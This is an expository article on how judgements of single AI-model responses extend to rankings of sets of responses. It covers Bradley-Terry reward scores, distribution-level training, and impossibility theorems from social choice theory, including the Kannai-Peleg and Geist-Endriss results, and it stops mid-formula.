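# When judgements of single responses determine preferences over sets of AI model outputs

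## What it means to prefer one set of responses to another

Ranking sets of objects is a field of economic theory that studies how a preference between single things carries over to a preference between groups of them. It grew largely out of work on voting, where an election can end in a tie and a voter then has to compare one set of tied winners with another. The same problem now comes up with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. People mostly judge these models by comparing one response with another, but a model can give many different responses to the same prompt, and users often see several at once. Judgements of single responses sometimes determine which set of responses is better, but not always.

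### From verdicts to scores

An item judgement is a person's verdict that one response to a prompt is better than another. To collect one, a developer shows an annotator a prompt and two responses and asks which is better. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes how annotators sometimes rank a longer list, which developers then often break up into pairs. Developers use these judgements in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes in three steps. They train a model to follow instructions, use human preferences to fit a reward model that can score any response, then adjust the first model so that its responses score well. Preference training is now one of several stages, alongside training on example answers and on tasks with checkable solutions. Lambert credits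 the preference stage mainly with teaching style and tastes that are hard to quantify.

The step from verdicts to scores usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that each response y has a hidden score r(y), and that the probability of a person choosing y over z depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

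Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible.

Suppose the prompt is "Suggest a game for a child's birthday party", and a parent ranks six responses a, b, c, d, e, f from best to worst, with illustrative scores of 10, 6, 5, 3, 1 and 0. Under Bradley-Terry, people would choose b over c about 73% of the time (a gap of 1) and a over b about 98% of the time (a gap of 4). Adding 100 to every score would change none of these probabilities, so f's score of 0 does not mean that f is worthless. When annotators disagree, the fitted scores still put the responses in one order. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, the responses are ordered by how often each beats a randomly drawn rival.

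### What training chooses

For each prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response, and the user sees one response sampled from this output distribution. Training usually adjusts these probabilities to maximise the average score of the responses, minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The ideal solution multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(βr), where r is the response's score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A larger β favours high-scoring responses more strongly.

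Suppose the starting model gives the six games equal probability. With β at 0.1, the trained model suggests game a 28% of the time and still suggests game f 10% of the time. With β at 1, it suggests game a 97% of the time. Both models are based on the same item judgements. If the parent gets a single draw, the model with β at 1 is clearly better. If an app displays four draws, that model will show game a all four times in about nine cases out of ten, and whether that is better than a mixed list depends on what the parent wants the list for.

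This kind of concentration is a normal result of maximising average reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that this objective can leave a model with most of its probability on a single output. With no penalty, the best solution for the six games is to suggest game a every time. Halpern and colleagues make the more general point that people end up judging the distribution. Even if a reward model aggregates human verdicts in an unobjectionable way, the resulting distribution can lack the aggregation's good properties.

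### Who picks from the set

A set of responses here means several responses to the same prompt, considered together. To say that one set is better than another, a person has to know how the responses will be used. The model may draw one at random, as when an app gives a parent a single game. The user may pick one, as when the app lists several games and the parent chooses. Or the user may use them all, as when the parent runs every game on the list.

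What it means to prefer one set to another affects how sets are ranked, even when there are only two objects. In their survey *Ranking Sets of Objects*, Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) take two objects, x better than y, and compare the sets {x}, {y} and {x, y}. They find a sensible defence for each of six rankings. In the table, ">" means "better than" and "=" means "equally good".

| Ranking | Who picks | What the person cares about |
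|---|---|---|
| {x} > {x, y} > {y} | Chance | The average result, whatever the odds |
| | All used together | x is welcome, y is unwelcome |
| {x} > {x, y} = {y} | Chance | Only the worst that could happen |
| {x} = {x, y} > {y} | Chance | Only the best that could happen |
| | The user | Only the item finally picked |
| {x, y} > {x} > {y} | The user | The item picked, and also having a choice |
| | All used together | Both are welcome |
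| {x} > {y} > {x, y} | All used together | Both are unwelcome, y more so |
| {x, y} > {x} = {y} | The user | Only having a choice |

Having a choice can be valuable even to someone who does not value choice for its own sake. A parent who prefers a to b today may change their mind by Saturday, or a may need a garden and it may rain that day. Keeping {a, b} open is then worth more than settling on a now, even though the parent currently prefers a.

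A different gap appears under joint use, where one ranking puts {x, y} at the very top and another puts it at the very bottom. These two rankings differ only in whether x and y are good to have at all, which comparing x with y cannot reveal. A parent who ranks e above f may think both are fine or may dread both.

### Lifting rules

Six responses form 63 non-empty sets, which make 1,953 pairs of sets to compare. Twenty responses form more than a million sets. Nobody can ask a person to make all those comparisons, so researchers try to infer the ranking of sets from the ranking of items, as *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Maly, 2021) explains. A lifting rule is a general method that takes any ranking of items and returns a ranking of sets or distributions.

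Nearly every such recipe meets the extension requirement, under which {x} ranks at least as high as {y} exactly when x ranks at least as high as y. *Manipulation of social choice correspondences under incomplete information* (2025) includes this in its definition of a rule. The requirement is mild, but someone who values a set purely for the choice it offers will rate all one-item sets equally, since none offers any. Maly mentions this as the standard exception.

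The requirement settles almost nothing about sets with more than one member. *Dynamic Preference Logic of Preference Lifting* (Chang, 2026) tabulates eighteen rules from the literature, which give different results even in easy cases. For example, if a is better than b and c, and f is worse than both, a rule that compares the best members favours {a, f} over {b, c}, while a rule that compares the worst members favours {b, c}. A rule that requires every member of one set to be at least as good as every member of the other gives no ranking.

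Chang proves that such disagreements cannot, in general, be explained as hidden differences about the items, because a change of lifting rule cannot be rewritten as a change in the item ranking. He illustrates this with a well-known experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which people choose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. People tend to choose the certain programme when the outcomes are given as numbers of survivors and the gamble when they are given as numbers of deaths. Their view on whether 600 survivors are better than 200 does not change. Chang's explanation is that people compare worst outcomes under the first description and best outcomes under the second. This is only one possible explanation,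 but the proof does not depend on it.

### Knowing the order and knowing the distances

Some rules need to know not only which item is better (ordinal information) but also by how much (cardinal information). Suppose one member of {a, f} or of {b, c} is picked at random, with equal odds for each member. The average scores are 5 and 5.5, so {b, c} ranks higher. If a's score rises from 10 to 12, the six games stay in the same order, but {a, f} now averages 6 and ranks higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the same kind of reversal to show why averages of merely ordinal numbers are meaningless.

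The classic way to measure distances is to offer gambles. Suppose f scores 0 and a scores 10. If the parent is indifferent between getting b for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of a and a 40% chance of f, then b scores 6. This method assumes that the parent values a gamble at its average score. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so multiplying every score by 4 and adding 1 doesn't change any comparison of averages.

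The choice of zero point doesn't affect how sets compare when one response is picked at random, but it can when the person uses all the responses and adds up their scores. Suppose a scores 10 and f scores 0, so that {a} and {a, f} both total 10. If we subtract 2 from every score, {a} has the higher total (8 against 6), but if we add 1 to every score, {a, f} does (12 against 11). So even cardinal scores, if their zero is arbitrary, don't determine whether a longer list is better unless someone also decides which responses are worth having.

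The gaps between Bradley-Terry scores probably don't measure importance, although their different sizes make the scores look cardinal. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare correcting an obvious spelling error with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everybody will choose the corrected response in both cases, so the model assigns both improvements a similarly large gap. The gap tracks how reliably people agree on a choice, and they can agree almost completely on something trivial. Real datasets make matters worse because they typically hold only one comparison for any given pair of responses, which can't show how often people would prefer each one. Wherever an average appears in the six games, the scores 10, 6, 5, 3, 1 and 0 stand for real differences in worth. A developer would have to argue that the scores from a fitted reward model do too.

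### Four possible answers

In some cases, judgements of single items determine every preference between sets. A parent who will choose from the list, and who cares only about the game chosen, ranks each set by its best member. The order of the six games is then enough to rank all 63 sets without scores or odds, and the 32 sets that contain game a tie at the top.

In other cases, judgements of single responses settle only some comparisons between sets. If the game is picked by chance and the parent does not know the odds, a cautious approach is to prefer one set to another only when each of its members is at least as good as each member of the other. This is called the Kelly rule, after the economist Jerry Kelly. Endriss (2020) asks students about a few such cases in *Set Preferences*, a university lecture. The rule ranks {a} above {b, c} because a is better than both b and c. It does not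 rank {b} against {a, c}, because the parent might gain or lose by choosing {a, c}. Of the 1,953 pairs of sets that six games allow, the Kelly rule settles 315, or about 16%. More information settles the rest. Given equal odds and the illustrative scores, for example, {a, c} averages 7.5, which beats b's 6.

Judgements of single items may also have no effect on which set someone prefers. A parent who only wants as many options as possible will prefer the longer list of games, however they rank the individual games.

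Finally, judgements of single responses can clash with the conditions that people impose on a ranking of sets. Even if each condition looks harmless alone, there may be no ranking that satisfies them all. Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg proved this in 1984 for two such conditions and any six ranked items. *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* (Geist and Endriss, 2011) reports 84 impossibility theorems of this type, found by computer search.

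### Scoring the distribution itself

A developer who cares about the whole set of responses can train for it directly with a distribution-level objective, which scores a model's output distribution, or a group of its samples, rather than each response alone. *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts such as a request to name one of the five oceans. All five answers are correct, so judging them on correctness produces a five-way tie. The target is for the model to name each ocean one fifth of the time.

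In the simplest version of the method, the model answers the same prompt 32 times, and each answer gets a reward equal to its target share minus its actual share in the group. Suppose the target share for "Pacific" is 0.2. If 16 of the 32 answers are "Pacific", each of those gets 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. If only two are, each gets about +0.14. The same correct answer is penalised or rewarded depending on the other answers in the group, which no fixed score for "Pacific" could reproduce. The method also can't reward "Arctic" if it never appears among the 32 answers.

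Without a target, the mix can drift. Kulkarni and colleagues also trained a model to solve mathematics problems, starting from a version that wrote its solutions in five languages in roughly equal shares. When they rewarded only correct answers, regardless of language, the model came to favour Chinese on grade-school problems and Spanish on competition problems. The drift need not have been random, because accuracy may differ between languages.

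Goals of this sort predate current chatbots. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) describes training a model that wrote short biographies so that every biography would concern a given profession and half would concern women. A reader can check the first requirement on a single biography, but the second applies only to the collection. The figure of one half, like the one fifth for the oceans, came from the researchers, not from comparing one text with another.

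## Six ranked responses whose sets cannot be ranked consistently

Suppose again that an app picks one game for the parent, who doesn't know the odds of getting each game and so can only compare sets of possible games. *A note on the extension of an order on a set* (Kannai and Peleg, 1984) shows that two conditions on such comparisons, dominance and independence, cannot both hold when there are six or more ranked items.

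A ranking of sets must be complete, meaning that of any two sets, one is better or they tie. It must also be transitive, meaning that if S is at least as good as T, and T is at least as good as U, then S is at least as good as U. Kannai and Peleg take "S is at least as good as T" to mean that, whatever reasonable device makes the choice, the person would rather it chose from S than from T. Below, "≥" means "at least as good as", and ">" and "=" keep their earlier meanings.

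### Dominance and independence

Dominance has two halves. For any set S and any response x outside it:

- if x is better than every member of S, adding x makes the set better;
- if x is worse than every member of S, adding x makes the set worse.

Economists also call this the Gärdenfors principle, after Peter Gärdenfors, who used a version of it in 1976 to study elections. If the app might suggest b or c, the parent should be glad to learn that it might also suggest a, and sorry to learn that it might also suggest f. Anyone who values a set by its average score, with equal odds for each response, will agree, because adding a response better than all the others always raises the average. The case is a little weaker when the odds are unknown, because an app that starts to suggest a might also start to suggest c more often than b, though the parent has no reason to expect this.

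Independence requires that if S > T and x belongs to neither set, then S with x added is at least as good as T with x added. Adding x may make the two sets equally good, but it may not reverse their order. Strict independence requires S to remain strictly better. Both conditions are natural if a set's value is the sum of its responses' values, because adding x then changes both totals by the same amount.

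So the usual argument for dominance appeals to averages, while the one for independence appeals to totals. Maly acknowledges the tension but thinks both conditions are reasonable when any member might affect the outcome and nobody can know how much. His examples include a tie that an unknown chairman will break and a committee whose members will turn out to have unequal influence. A chatbot whose response probabilities are hidden from its users seems similar enough to the chairman for the same reasoning to apply.

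### Only the best and worst members can count

Kannai and Peleg prove as a lemma that if both conditions hold, every set must tie with the set of its best and worst members.

Take {a, b, c, d}. Start from {a} and add b, then c. Each newcomer is worse than everything already there, so by dominance {a} > {a, b} > {a, b, c}. Now add d to the first and last of these. By independence,

{a, d} ≥ {a, b, c, d}.

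Then work upwards from {d}, adding c and then b. Each newcomer is better than everything already there, so {b, c, d} > {c, d} > {d}. Add a to the first and last, and independence gives

{a, b, c, d} ≥ {a, d}.

The two sets therefore tie. The same argument works for any set of three or more responses. (Sets of one or two already consist of their best and worst members.)

The lemma sorts the 63 sets of the six games into at most 21 levels, one for each single game and one for each pair. All 16 sets that contain both a and f tie, so {a, b, c, d, f} is no better than {a, e, f}. Many people will think this is wrong, because the first set has four decent games and the second has only one. But their objection assumes that more good games make a bad draw less likely, and the parent in this example has no information about the odds.

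Barberà, Barrett and Pattanaik (1984), in *On Some Axioms for Ranking Sets of Alternatives*, reach the same conclusion from two conditions that they consider fairly mild, and they describe the conclusion as restrictive. In their survey, Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik show that, for a transitive ranking, it still follows from independence and simple dominance, a much weaker form of dominance which requires that {x} > {x, y} > {y} whenever x is better than y. They also describe rankings that compare sets by their middle members, which would separate {a, b, f} from {a, e, f} by comparing b with e. Anyone who finds that more sensible has to give up one of the two conditions.

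### The contradiction

The proof depends on a single comparison between {c}, which yields c for certain, and {b, e}, which might yield b or e. Because the ranking is complete, either {c} > {b, e} or {b, e} ≥ {c}.

Suppose first that {c} > {b, e}.

1. Add f to both sets. By independence, {c, f} ≥ {b, e, f}.
2. Fill in the middle of each set, which the lemma allows because only the best and worst members count. This gives {c, d, e, f} ≥ {b, c, d, e, f}.
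3. But b is better than c, d, e and f, so by dominance {b, c, d, e, f} > {c, d, e, f}. This is a contradiction.

Suppose instead that {b, e} ≥ {c}.

1. By dominance {c} > {c, d} > {d}, so {b, e} > {d}.
2. Add a to both sets. By independence, {a, b, e} ≥ {a, d}.
3. Fill in the middle of each set again, which gives {a, b, c, d, e} ≥ {a, b, c, d}.
4. But e is worse than a, b, c and d, so by dominance {a, b, c, d} > {a, b, c, d, e}. This is also a contradiction.

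Each possibility leads to a contradiction, so no complete and transitive ranking of the 63 sets satisfies both conditions. The result also holds for more than six responses, because the same argument applies to any six of them.

### Why six

The same two arguments apply whenever a response y ranks strictly between x and z. If some response is worse than all three, {y} cannot be better than {x, z}. If some response is better than all three, {x, z} cannot be better than {y}. When both exist, {y} and {x, z} must tie.

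With a above and f below, {b, e} must therefore tie with {c} and, for the same reason, with {d}. But {c} is better than {d}, so {b, e} cannot tie with both. This contradiction takes six responses, with b and e at the ends, c and d between them, a above and f below.

With five responses there is only one forced tie of this kind, between {c} and {b, d}, and nothing contradicts it. Lahiri (1999), in *Extension Functions on Power Sets*, credits Bandyopadhyay with a possibility result for five items in 1988 and adds a different one. Here is a ranking of the sets of five responses that satisfies both conditions, where every longer set sits level with the pair of its best and worst members:

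{a} > {a, b} > {a, c} > {a, d} > {b} > {b, c} > {c} = {b, d} = {a, e} > {c, d} > {d} > {b, e} > {c, e} > {d, e} > {e}

It is consistent but not obviously sensible. The parent would rather take a chance between a and d than have b for certain, yet would rather have d for certain than take a chance between b and e. Some of this is unavoidable, because e is worse than d and the conditions therefore force {a, d} to be at least as good as {b}, however little the parent likes risk. It is hard to see why a fifth game that neither set contains should determine how they compare. So the two conditions are questionable even with five items, where they do not yet contradict each other.

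### Contradictions with three or four responses

Strict independence brings the threshold down to three. Barberà and Pattanaik (1984), in *Extending an order on a set to the power set*, proved this with only simple dominance on the other side, and the argument takes two lines:

- {a} > {a, b}, so adding c gives {a, c} > {a, b, c};
- {b, c} > {c}, so adding a gives {a, b, c} > {a, c}.

Each set would have to be strictly better than the other. The argument does not require the ranking to be complete or transitive, so leaving some sets unranked does not avoid the contradiction. Under plain independence, the same two lines would show only that each set is at least as good as the other, which is a tie.

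Adding neutrality also lowers the threshold. Neutrality means that the names of the items make no difference, so two comparisons with the same pattern must come out the same way. One such pattern is a single response against a pair with one response ranked above it and one below. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik prove that with four or more items, no complete and transitive ranking satisfies dominance, independence and neutrality.

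The argument about surrounding pairs gives a quick proof. The set {b} cannot be better than {a, c} because d is worse than all three responses, and {b, d} cannot be better than {c} because a is better than all three. These two comparisons have the same pattern, so by neutrality a response in the middle must always tie with the pair around it. Then {b} and {c} both tie with {a, d}, so they tie with each other, which contradicts dominance.

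Neutrality is a natural demand when only the order of the items is known, because nothing in the order distinguishes one such comparison from another. It is much less natural when we also know how far apart the items are. A parent who thinks b is nearly as good as a, and c only slightly better than d, has an excellent reason to prefer {b} to {a, d} and {a, d} to {c}. The five-item ranking above isn't neutral either, since it places {b} above {a, e} and {a, e} above {d}.

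### Adding scores and averaging them

People often rank sets by adding or averaging the scores of the responses in them. Both methods give a complete and transitive ranking, so each must violate one of the conditions. Kannai and Peleg credit the economist Peter Fishburn with pointing out which condition each method violates.

Ranking sets by the sum of their scores violates dominance. With the illustrative scores of 10, 6, 5, 3, 1 and 0, {b} totals 6 and {b, d} totals 9, so adding a game worse than b improves the set. Moving the zero point does not fix this. Dominance requires {a} to beat {a, b}, which needs b's score to be below zero, and {b, c} to beat {c}, which needs it to be above zero. The sum does satisfy independence, even in its strict form.

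Averaging satisfies dominance but violates independence. {b} ranks above {a, e} because it averages 6 and {a, e} averages 5.5. Adding f to both sets reverses the order, since {b, f} averages 3 and {a, e, f} averages about 3.67. This happens because f makes up half of the first set but only a third of the second. If the parent knows that the app picks with equal odds, the reversal is reasonable, because f is more likely to come up in the first case. Independence is attractive only when nobody knows how much weight an added response gets. When the probabilities are known, a better version of independence requires the order to stay the same when the same response is mixed into both sides with the same probability, and averaging satisfies that.

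Kannai and Peleg were surprised that the problem extends beyond totals and averages to every other method, such as judging a set by its worst member. They suggest that this is why no standard way of ranking sets has emerged, though they add that many particular problems have satisfactory solutions.

### Leaving some sets unranked

Giving up completeness may be the least damaging way to avoid the inconsistency. Kannai and Peleg point to a partial ranking that satisfies both conditions for any finite number of items. It ranks S at least as high as T when S's best member is at least as good as T's best and S's worst is at least as good as T's worst. Maly notes that any transitive ranking of all the sets that satisfies dominance and independence must agree with this partial ranking on every pair of sets the partial ranking compares. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik show that, with four or more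 items, the partial ranking is the only one of these that also satisfies neutrality.

Of the 1,953 pairs of sets drawn from the six games, it ranks 1,359 strictly, treats 198 as ties and leaves 396 open, or about 20%. The Kelly rule settles only 315. The open pairs are those in which one set lies strictly inside the range of the other, such as {c} and {b, e}, the comparison that started the proof. A parent who hates risk and a parent who enjoys it could reasonably disagree about these pairs even if they rank the games in the same order.

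Two partial rankings common in voting theory, due to Fishburn and Gärdenfors, satisfy dominance but not independence. Both rank {a} above {a, c}, so independence requires them to rank {a, d} against {a, c, d} as well, but they leave those two sets unranked. A cautious person might reasonably do the same, since with unknown odds it is unclear whether adding c makes {a, d} better or worse.

### Weakening a condition

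Someone who needs to rank every pair of sets can weaken dominance instead. Barberà and Pattanaik prove that, for any finite number of items, a complete ranking can satisfy independence and agree with the Kelly rule wherever that rule ranks one set strictly above another. One such ranking compares sets by their worst members. Among sets with the same worst member, it ranks the single-member set lowest and all the others equal. This ranking is consistent, but it ignores almost everything good in a set. For example, it ties {a, f} with {e, f}, even though a is the best game and e is the second-worst.

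Weakening independence seems less damaging. Ranking sets by their average score satisfies dominance but not independence, and it requires equal odds and meaningful scores. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik also describe complete rankings that use only the order of the items, satisfy dominance, and apply independence only in restricted cases, such as when the added item is worse than everything in both sets. Under that restriction, independence still applies when f is added in the first half of the proof, but not when a is added in the second half. It is harder to explain why adding an item at the bottom should preserve the order of two sets while adding one at the top may reverse it.

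### Ranking only some of the sets

Both theorems assume that someone wants to rank every non-empty set. Maly reports that with exactly six items, leaving out a single set can make dominance and independence compatible. Leaving out {e, f} works because building {d, e, f} up from {f} by adding ever better games requires passing through {e, f}, and without that step the lemma fails where the proof uses it. Leaving out {a, f} doesn't help, because no set in the proof contains both a and f. The approach doesn't extend to seven games, because the best six still produce the contradiction by themselves.

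Leaving more sets out of the ranking can make a consistent ranking possible for any number of items. In *Preference Orders on Families of Sets*, Maly, Truszczyński and Woltran (2019) treat the items as points in a network and rank only the connected sets. Their motivating example is research groups dividing a corridor of offices into unbroken stretches. They show that if the network has no loops, a ranking of the connected sets can satisfy both dominance and strict independence, whatever the order of the items. If the network has a loop, this is impossible for at least one order. Requiring only plain independence extends the result to only modestly more networks.

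This applies to an app that always keeps one standard suggestion among its possible responses. If the standard suggestion is c, the network has c at the centre and a line from c to each other game. It has no loops, and its connected sets are the single games and every set that contains c. So neither theorem prevents the parent from ranking all 32 sets that contain c. The three-item contradiction needed {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}, and {a, b} is no longer among the sets to compare.

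It can be hard to tell whether an arbitrary collection of sets has a consistent ranking. Maly proves that the problem is NP-complete for dominance and independence when the sets are listed and the order of the items is given, so every known general method can take exponentially long in the worst case. A developer who wants a guarantee before knowing how a user ranks the responses has a harder problem (Π₂ᵖ-complete), because the collection must have a consistent ranking for every possible order of the responses. The difficulty can grow exponentially again if a compact rule describes the collection instead of a list. These are worst-case results, though, and shouldn't worry anyone with a handful of responses. Geist and Endriss, for instance, ran their computer search on all the sets of up to eight items.

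Comparing only sets of the same size avoids the problem. Dominance compares a set with a larger one, and independence uses the ranking of two sets to constrain the ranking of two larger ones, so neither condition applies if every set has four members. Maly and colleagues credit this observation to Walter Bossert's 1995 work. It matters for language models because developers often score groups of a fixed size, such as the 32 answers per prompt in the ocean experiment. (Unlike sets, those groups can contain the same answer several times.) The Kannai-Peleg theorem therefore does not prevent developers from ranking such groups, but the two conditions do not help to rank them either. A ranking that put {c, d, e, f} above {a, b, c, d} would satisfy both. Ruling that out requires a condition that compares groups of equal size, such as responsiveness, under which replacing one member with a better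 response improves the group.

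## Aversion to uncertainty and ranking by the worst and best response

Much of the trouble with the six games came from comparisons like {b} against {a, c}, where one set offers a middling game and the other might yield a better or a worse one. The order of the games does not settle these comparisons, but a cautious parent will still have a preference. A computer search showed that, with four or more responses, no ranking of sets meets a condition expressing caution together with three others. This disproved a theorem, published by three economists in 2000, that exactly one ranking meets all four.

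As before, the app picks one game and the parent doesn't know the odds.

### Two attitudes to uncertainty

Take any three responses, with x better than y and y better than z. Simple uncertainty aversion requires {y} > {x, z}, so the parent prefers b for certain to a chance between a and c. Simple uncertainty appeal requires the opposite, {x, z} > {y}. ("Simple" means that the condition only mentions sets of one or two responses.)

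Both conditions are more extreme than they look, because they apply to every such triple, however far apart the responses are. With the illustrative scores, under uncertainty aversion the parent must take e (worth 1) over a gamble between a (worth 10) and f (worth 0). Under uncertainty appeal, the parent must take the same gamble over getting b (worth 6) for certain. Most people would probably choose the certain response in some of these comparisons and gamble in others.

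Geist and Endriss show that with four or more responses, neither attitude is compatible with dominance and independence. The reason is the one given earlier, in the argument about a response and a pair containing one better and one worse response. The incompatibility remains even if some sets are left unranked. A consistently cautious parent therefore has to accept weaker conditions. The obvious candidate is simple dominance, which only requires {x} > {x, y} > {y} whenever x is better than y.

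### Rules that look at the worst and best members

The min-max rule compares two sets by their worst members and, if those are the same, by their best. The max-min rule compares the best members first and uses the worst to break ties. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2000) proposed both in *Choice under complete uncertainty* as alternatives to rules based only on worst outcomes. The best known rule of that kind, maximin, has no tie-breaker.

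Leximin first compares the worst members of two sets. If they are the same, it removes that member from both sets and compares the next worst, and so on. If one set runs out first, the other ranks higher. Under median rules, each set ranks equally with its middle member, or with the set of its middle two if it has an even number of members. The table shows which set each rule prefers in three comparisons.

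| Rule | {b} or {a, c} | {a, d} or {b, d} | {a, b, d} or {a, c, d} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | {b} | Tie | Tie |
| Min-max | {b} | {a, d} | Tie |
| Leximin | {b} | {a, d} | {a, b, d} |
| Max-min | {a, c} | {a, d} | Tie |
| Median | Not settled | Not settled | {a, b, d} |

Median rules do not determine the first two columns because the median of a pair of responses is the pair itself, so they need a separate rule for ranking pairs.

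Maximin's ties are a weakness. It ranks {a, b} no higher than {b}, which violates simple dominance, and it ranks a chance of the best game and a chance of the second-best equally when both come with a chance of d. Min-max was meant to remove these ties while keeping maximin's caution.

### The false theorem

A characterisation of a rule is a list of conditions that the rule satisfies and no other rule does. It lets people judge the rule by judging the conditions. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu claimed that min-max is the only complete and transitive ranking that satisfies these four:

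- simple dominance;
- independence;
- simple uncertainty aversion;
- simple top monotonicity, which requires {x, z} > {y, z} whenever x is better than y and y is better than z.

They made a matching claim for max-min. It replaces uncertainty aversion with uncertainty appeal and uses a mirror-image condition called simple bottom monotonicity, which requires {x, y} > {x, z}.

*A note on Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu's "Choice under complete uncertainty"* (Arlegi, 2003) points out that each of the two rules violates independence, one of its own conditions. An example with four games, a to d from best to worst, shows this for min-max. Min-max ranks {b} above {a, c} because b is better than c. When d is added to both sets, it becomes the worst member of each, so their best members break the tie, and {a, c, d} ranks above {b, d} because a is better than b. Adding the same game to both sets has reversed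 their order, which independence forbids.

Max-min fails in the same way when a response better than all the others is added to both sets. In Maly's example, it ranks {b, d} above {c}, but when a is added to both, it ranks {a, c} above {a, b, d}.

Maximin never violates independence, because it compares sets only by their worst members. Adding the same game to two sets can remove a difference between their worst members but cannot reverse it. The tie-breaker that lets min-max satisfy simple dominance also makes it violate independence.

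The mistake is easier to understand in light of the three-game case, where the theorem is true. There the four conditions force a single ranking, and it is min-max:

{a} > {a, b} > {b} > {a, c} = {a, b, c} > {b, c} > {c}

Testing the claim on three games would not have revealed the error. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik included both claims in their survey, and Maly notes that they still appear in the version published in 2004, a year after Arlegi's note corrected the error.

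### Why no other rule fits

Arlegi's counterexample left open whether some other ranking satisfies the four conditions. Geist and Endriss proved that no ranking does when there are at least four responses. Their proof has three parts.

1. By uncertainty aversion {b} > {a, c}. Add d to both, and independence gives {b, d} ≥ {a, c, d}.
2. By simple dominance {c, d} > {d}. Add a to both, and independence gives {a, c, d} ≥ {a, d}.
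3. By top monotonicity {a, d} > {b, d}.

Parts 2 and 3 together give {a, c, d} > {b, d}, which contradicts part 1. So no ranking satisfies the four conditions, contrary to the published theorem that one does. The proof uses transitivity but not completeness.

All four conditions are needed for the contradiction. For each choice of three conditions, Geist and Endriss used a computer to construct a ranking that satisfies them when there are four responses. If we drop simple dominance, for instance, we can rank every smaller set above every larger one. If we drop top monotonicity, we can treat {a, d} and {b, d} as equally good, roughly as maximin does.

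Independence seems the most natural condition to give up, since min-max is still available without it. Arlegi found a correct characterisation of min-max, which keeps uncertainty aversion and top monotonicity and adds monotone consistency, which says that if S is at least as good as T, then S and T combined are at least as good as T. Very little independence can then be restored, because Geist and Endriss found that these three conditions already conflict with bottom independence, which applies only when the added response is worse than everything in both sets. Uncertainty aversion gives {c} > {a, d}, so monotone consistency gives {a, c, d} ≥ {a, d}, and this derivation can replace part 2 of the proof.

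Leximin, by contrast, satisfies bottom independence, so it still prefers {b, d} to {a, c, d} after d is added. But its ranking can reverse when the new game is the best one. Leximin ranks {b, c} above {c}, but when a is added to both sets, it ranks {a, c} above {a, b, c}, because the second-worst game is a in the first set and b in the second. A parent who wanted b as a possibility would now prefer to be without it. That may be defensible if game a is less likely when the list is longer, but the parent was supposed to know nothing about the odds.

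### Searching for contradictions by computer

Geist and Endriss found the four-condition theorem through a systematic search. They collected 20 conditions from the literature, including basic ones such as transitivity, and tested every combination of them for collections of up to eight items.

A search like this is useful only if its results for small cases also hold for large ones. Suppose someone had a ranking of all the nonempty sets that can be formed from ten games, and the ranking satisfied some list of conditions. If we remove six of the games and every set that contains any of them, the ranking of the 15 remaining sets still satisfies any condition of the form "for all sets and all responses", because there are only fewer cases to check. So if no ranking works for four games, none works for ten. The argument can fail for a condition that requires some response to exist, since that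 response might be among those removed. Geist and Endriss therefore allow such conditions only when the response must belong to a set that the condition already mentions, because the response then remains whenever the set does.

They then translated each small case into statements that are either true or false. For six games there is one statement for every ordered pair of sets ("S is at least as good as T") and one for every ordered pair of games, which makes 63² + 6² = 4,005. Independence turns into a long list of clauses, one for each choice of S, T and x:

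- S is not at least as good as T, or
- T is at least as good as S, or
- S with x added is at least as good as T with x added.

At least one of the three has to be true. A SAT solver is a program for problems of this kind. It either finds a way to make every clause true, which gives a ranking, or proves that no such ranking exists. Checking the rankings one by one would take far too long, because the sets that can be formed from six games have about 1.5 × 10⁹⁷ complete and transitive rankings. The solver confirmed the Kannai-Peleg theorem in about five seconds.

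Testing every combination of the twenty conditions at eight different numbers of items gives about 8.4 million problems, which would take roughly 100 days at one second each. Geist and Endriss finished in about a day because most answers follow from others. Contradictory conditions stay contradictory when we add conditions or items, and consistent conditions stay consistent when we remove them. Geist and Endriss found 312,432 contradictory combinations, which reduce to the 84 theorems when we keep only those where every condition is needed and the number of items is as small as possible.

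Counting all 84 theorems as discoveries overstates the result somewhat, because a few were already known, many follow easily from others, and one merely states that no ranking can satisfy both uncertainty aversion and uncertainty appeal. But some were surprising. All previously known contradictions started at three, four or six items, and the search found others that start at five, seven and eight. It also found some that involve no form of dominance. With five items, for example, no complete and transitive ranking satisfies strict independence, uncertainty aversion and monotone consistency.

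Geist and Endriss could not express neutrality in the formal language of their search, because it refers to every possible way of renaming the items, so the four-item contradiction that depends on neutrality is not among the 84. The search would also have missed any contradiction that needs nine or more items. Geist and Endriss chose their 20 conditions for cases where chance picks from the set and the odds are unknown. They suggest running the same search for sets from which the user picks, where they knew of no impossibility theorems.

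### Degrees of caution

*Relative uncertainty aversion and additively representable set rankings* (Bossert and Slinko, 2004) describes rankings between the extremes of uncertainty aversion and uncertainty appeal. It keeps dominance but applies independence only when the sets share a worst member and the new response is better than everything in both, or when they share a best member and the new response is worse than everything in both. The sets {b} and {a, c} share neither, so the counterexample to min-max no longer applies. This weaker independence is still enough to rank every set equal to the pair of its best and worst members.

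Their third condition, translation neutrality, requires that the order of two sets stay the same if their best members both move up one place in the list, or if their worst members both move down one place.

The rankings that satisfy all three conditions form a single scale, marked by a number γ between 0 and 1. Each of them amounts to giving every set a weighted average of two positions, where a is in position 1, b in position 2, and so on:

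γ × (position of best member) + (1 − γ) × (position of worst member)

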